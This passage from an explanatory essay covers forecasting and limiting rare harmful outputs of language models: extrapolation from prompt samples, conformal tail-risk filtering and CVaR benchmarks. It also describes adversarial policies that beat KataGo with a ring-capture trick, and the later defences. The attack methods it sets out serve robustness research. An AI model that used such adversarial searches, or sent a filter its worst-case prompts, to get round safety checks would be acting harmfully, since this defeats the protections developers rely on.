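The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating over six powers of ten, and they tested at most about three.

They also assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Developers can come close to this by drawing test prompts from past usage or a small trial release. After release, they can keep measuring with real prompts instead of relying on the assumption, and watch whether the highest elicitation probability is rising. None of this covers people who change their prompts in response to the model's refusals, a case Jones and colleagues did not study.

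### When the test lacks a rare kind of prompt

Forecasts can fail even when the inputs in testing and use come from the same distribution. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured risk as the probability that the model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

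They trace the errors to three sources. One is noise in the ten highest scores, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high and may explain why Jones and colleagues' line was too low only a third of the time. Another is that the true tail may curve away from the line in either direction. The most dangerous is a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. If one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that the model handles badly, a test of 1,000 prompts will miss the trick 90% of the time, and the line will then describe only the ordinary prompts. A million prompts from users will include the trick about 100 times.

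A better curve can't solve this last problem if the model's behaviour on common prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model so that its highest scores lie closer to the line. In two artificial settings, a password game and a grid with rare traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. On toxic prompts, it reduced the squared error for one small model by a median factor of 3.3, so the forecast error itself fell by a little less than half.

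Other researchers avoid extrapolation by sampling rare failures more efficiently. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and some beginnings are more likely than others to lead to a harmful ending. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activity to identify these beginnings and draw more of their samples from them. A failure with a probability of one in a million might require three stages, each with a probability of one in 100. An evaluator can estimate each stage from a few thousand samples and multiply the results. But this works only if the evaluator can recognise which beginnings are likely to lead to harm, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately producing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

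Estimates of rare events also need a suitable scoring rule. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero has almost no error when error is measured as a simple difference, but infinite error on a logarithmic scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a rule that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

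### Limiting the tail with human ratings

A developer may want to limit the tail rather than forecast it. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this by filtering a model's answers. The method is a form of *conformal* risk control, which uses a rated sample to set a cut-off with a stated level of confidence.

Human ratings are the standard for harm in this method, but people can't rate every answer in use. An automatic program such as Detoxify, which scores text for toxicity, can. Its scores may disagree with human ones, and nobody knows in advance what cut-off is safe. Chen and colleagues find one as follows:

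1. Draw $n$ prompts from the population of prompts that users will send.
2. Have the model write several answers to each prompt, and have people rate them all for harm.
3. For a possible cut-off $\lambda$, keep only the answers with an automatic score below $\lambda$.
4. Give each prompt the worst human rating among the answers that remain, or 0 if none remain.
5. Calculate the CVaR of these $n$ ratings and add an allowance for sampling error.
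6. Repeat this for other cut-offs, and choose the highest one at which the result, there and at every lower cut-off, stays within the limit $\alpha$.

The condition in the last step is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}(\lambda) + z\,\frac{\hat\sigma(\lambda)}{\sqrt{n}} \le \alpha,$$

where $z$ is 1.64 for 95% confidence. To get $\hat\sigma$ for the worst 5%, one raises every rating below the 95th percentile to that percentile, takes the standard deviation and divides by 0.05. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 prompts have ratings of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the 95th percentile exactly 0.1, while 25 have ratings of 0.2 and 25 have 0.6. The CVaR is 0.4 and the allowance is 0.08. A developer with a limit of 0.45 would have to choose a stricter cut-off.

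The system writes several answers, discards those that score above the cut-off and may return any of the rest. If none remain, it declines to answer. This procedure guarantees that the CVaR of human-rated harm will be at most $\alpha$, with a confidence that approaches at least 95% as the rated sample grows. The guarantee holds even if the automatic scores are nearly useless, because the human ratings then lead to a very low cut-off. With such a low cut-off, the system often declines to answer or has to write many more answers.

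According to the paper's introduction, its guarantees hold for finite samples, but the main theorem applies only as the sample size approaches infinity. This matters most for rare disasters. Suppose that at some cut-off, one prompt in 1,000 leads to an answer rated 1 and the rest to answers rated practically 0. The true CVaR for the worst 5% is $0.001/0.05 = 0.02$. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no disasters. The estimated CVaR and the allowance are then both practically 0, so a developer with a limit of 0.01 would accept the cut-off. The risk of exceeding the limit is therefore at least 37%, rather than the nominal 5%.

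Chen and colleagues also describe more conservative bounds that hold for any sample size. One uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far an observed distribution can be from the true one. With 1,000 ratings of 0, it allows up to 4.3% of prompts to have the worst rating, so the bound on the CVaR is 0.86, too high to be useful. In this special case, the $3/n$ rule gives a bound of 0.06, which still exceeds the developer's limit.

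The guarantee also fails if users send different prompts from those in the sample, if the developer changes the model without recalibrating, or if users judge harm differently from the raters. An opponent can cause the first failure deliberately by sending only the worst prompts. Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only the average over the tail. A limit of 0.02 would allow the one-in-1,000 disaster above, which means 1,000 disasters a day at a million daily prompts.

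### SHARP and its tail scores

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used CVaR to compare 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three other models' scores would have been preferable, but the three AI judges included two of the models under test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. If these scores are $h_1$ to $h_4$, the combined risk is

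$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{4}\log(1-h_i),$$

which grows sharply as any score approaches 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average risk (0.16) and the lowest CVaR for the worst 5% of prompts (1.69). Llama 3.1 405B had the highest of both, at 2.15 and 8.40.

The published averages and CVaRs don't show what the abstract claims, that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their tails. Ranking the models by average gives the same order as ranking them by CVaR, except that one adjacent pair is swapped, and no two models with averages within 10% of each other differ by more than about 13% in CVaR. On these prompts, the average would have been almost as good a guide to the tail as the CVaR itself. The worst 5% consists of only about 45 prompts, and Abhishek and colleagues caution that the scores don't estimate real-world rates of harm.

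### A trained opponent for KataGo

All the methods so far describe failures on prompts drawn from some population. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead searched deliberately for failures in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Before each move, KataGo examines an adjustable number of possible continuations, measured in *visits*. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits it was already much stronger than the best human players.

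Researchers trained a second program, an *adversary*, only to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could query KataGo's neural network to predict the replies. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games (95% interval 58% to 84%).

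The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by leading it to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group. KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often lowers that estimate only one move before the capture.

A strong human player on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The weakness also exists in other programs. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without having trained against either.

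Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo in ordinary play since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before.

### Later defences

Wang and colleagues made the first patch during the original study. An early adversary had won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into ending the game too soon. They added a rule that prevented this, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games. They then repeated the training against the patched program and got the adversary that captures rings.

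From December 2022, KataGo's developers included positions from the ring attack in its training. The existing adversary soon won almost no games, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the new version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions and two other defences. In one, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a Go program on a *vision transformer*, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the type KataGo uses.

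| Program under attack | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | 10 million visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 97% | not given | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | not given | not given |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | not given |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | not given |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% | not given |
| Vision transformer | not given | 78% | not given |

(The percentages are the adversary's win rates.)

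The win rates against the May 2024 version of KataGo appear to be the most recent for any official version. They are higher than the rates against the two previous versions, but each version faced a different adversary, so the increase may come from better attacks rather than a weaker program. The defences did make attacks harder. An entirely new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

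The nine-round defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary play. The original won 66% of games against the defended version when both used 4,096 visits.

Most of the attacks that beat the defended programs were variations on the ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about this research, KataGo's developer pointed out that two attacks with different names both belong to this class. Another attack, which is not a ring variation, gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. The programs had trained on many examples of rings and still failed on new variants, although people who understand one variant can easily handle the others.

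### A low percentile and a worst case

A Go program's result in each game is a win or a loss. If it wins 99.9% of ordinary games, every percentile of its results down to the worst 0.1% is a win. Let $P(o)$ be the share of games against opponents of type $o$, and $\ell(o)$ the program's loss rate against them. Ordinary games estimate the average

$$\sum_o P(o)\,\ell(o),$$

while the worst case is

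$$\max_o \ell(o).$$

An opponent that appears in one game in a billion adds at most one billionth to the program's average loss rate, even if it wins every time. Playing more games makes the estimate of the average more precise, but it can't limit the maximum loss rate against any one opponent, because $P(o)$, the probability of facing opponent $o$, can be arbitrarily small. Percentiles and CVaR have the same limitation, since both depend on how often each opponent appears. An attacker changes those frequencies by setting $P(o)$ to 1 for the opponent that the program handles worst.

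Extrapolation doesn't provide a limit either. In the formula of Jones and colleagues, the highest elicitation probability approaches 1 as the number of prompts grows. In the example above, it passes one half at about 2.4 billion prompts, which is how many a user would need to send at random to expect one that elicits the output half the time. Someone who searches systematically may need far fewer.

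A search for attacks can establish a lower bound on how bad the worst case is. If one adversary wins 97% of its games against a program, the program's worst-case loss rate is at least 97%. A failed search is much weaker evidence about the worst case. During the nine rounds, three versions of KataGo seemed to resist the adversaries trained against them, but the final adversary beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck.

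They therefore measure robustness by the computing power an attacker needs. Training the adversary that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo took 9% of the computing power used to train it. This is an upper limit, because a better attack might need less.

### Whether people have comparable weaknesses

Tseng and colleagues propose a human standard for worst-case performance. An all-knowing observer chooses when a person of ordinary skill takes over from the program. If that person would consistently and intentionally achieve a much better result, the program is not *human-robust*. None of the defended Go programs met this standard, because amateurs can defend against the attacks almost every time.

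The standard covers whether people share the program's weaknesses, but not whether they have others of their own. A fair test would give an opponent the same advantages against a person that KataGo's adversary had against the program. That adversary trained for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on one graphics processor, against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its losses. A person who lost a large group of stones to the same trick twice would probably watch for it in the third game.

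Research on images allows a partial comparison between programs and people. Tiny changes to a photograph can make an image-recognition program confidently call an elephant a clock, when a person would still see an elephant. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that such changes can also influence people's perception. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably anticipate which label a program will give to an altered image, though this doesn't mean they would make the same mistake themselves. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and programs dropped to near chance once the experimenters controlled for details such as which images and labels they offered.

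These studies used images designed to fool programs, so they test whether people share the programs' weaknesses. To find weaknesses that only people have, an experimenter would have to train the adversary on people's responses.
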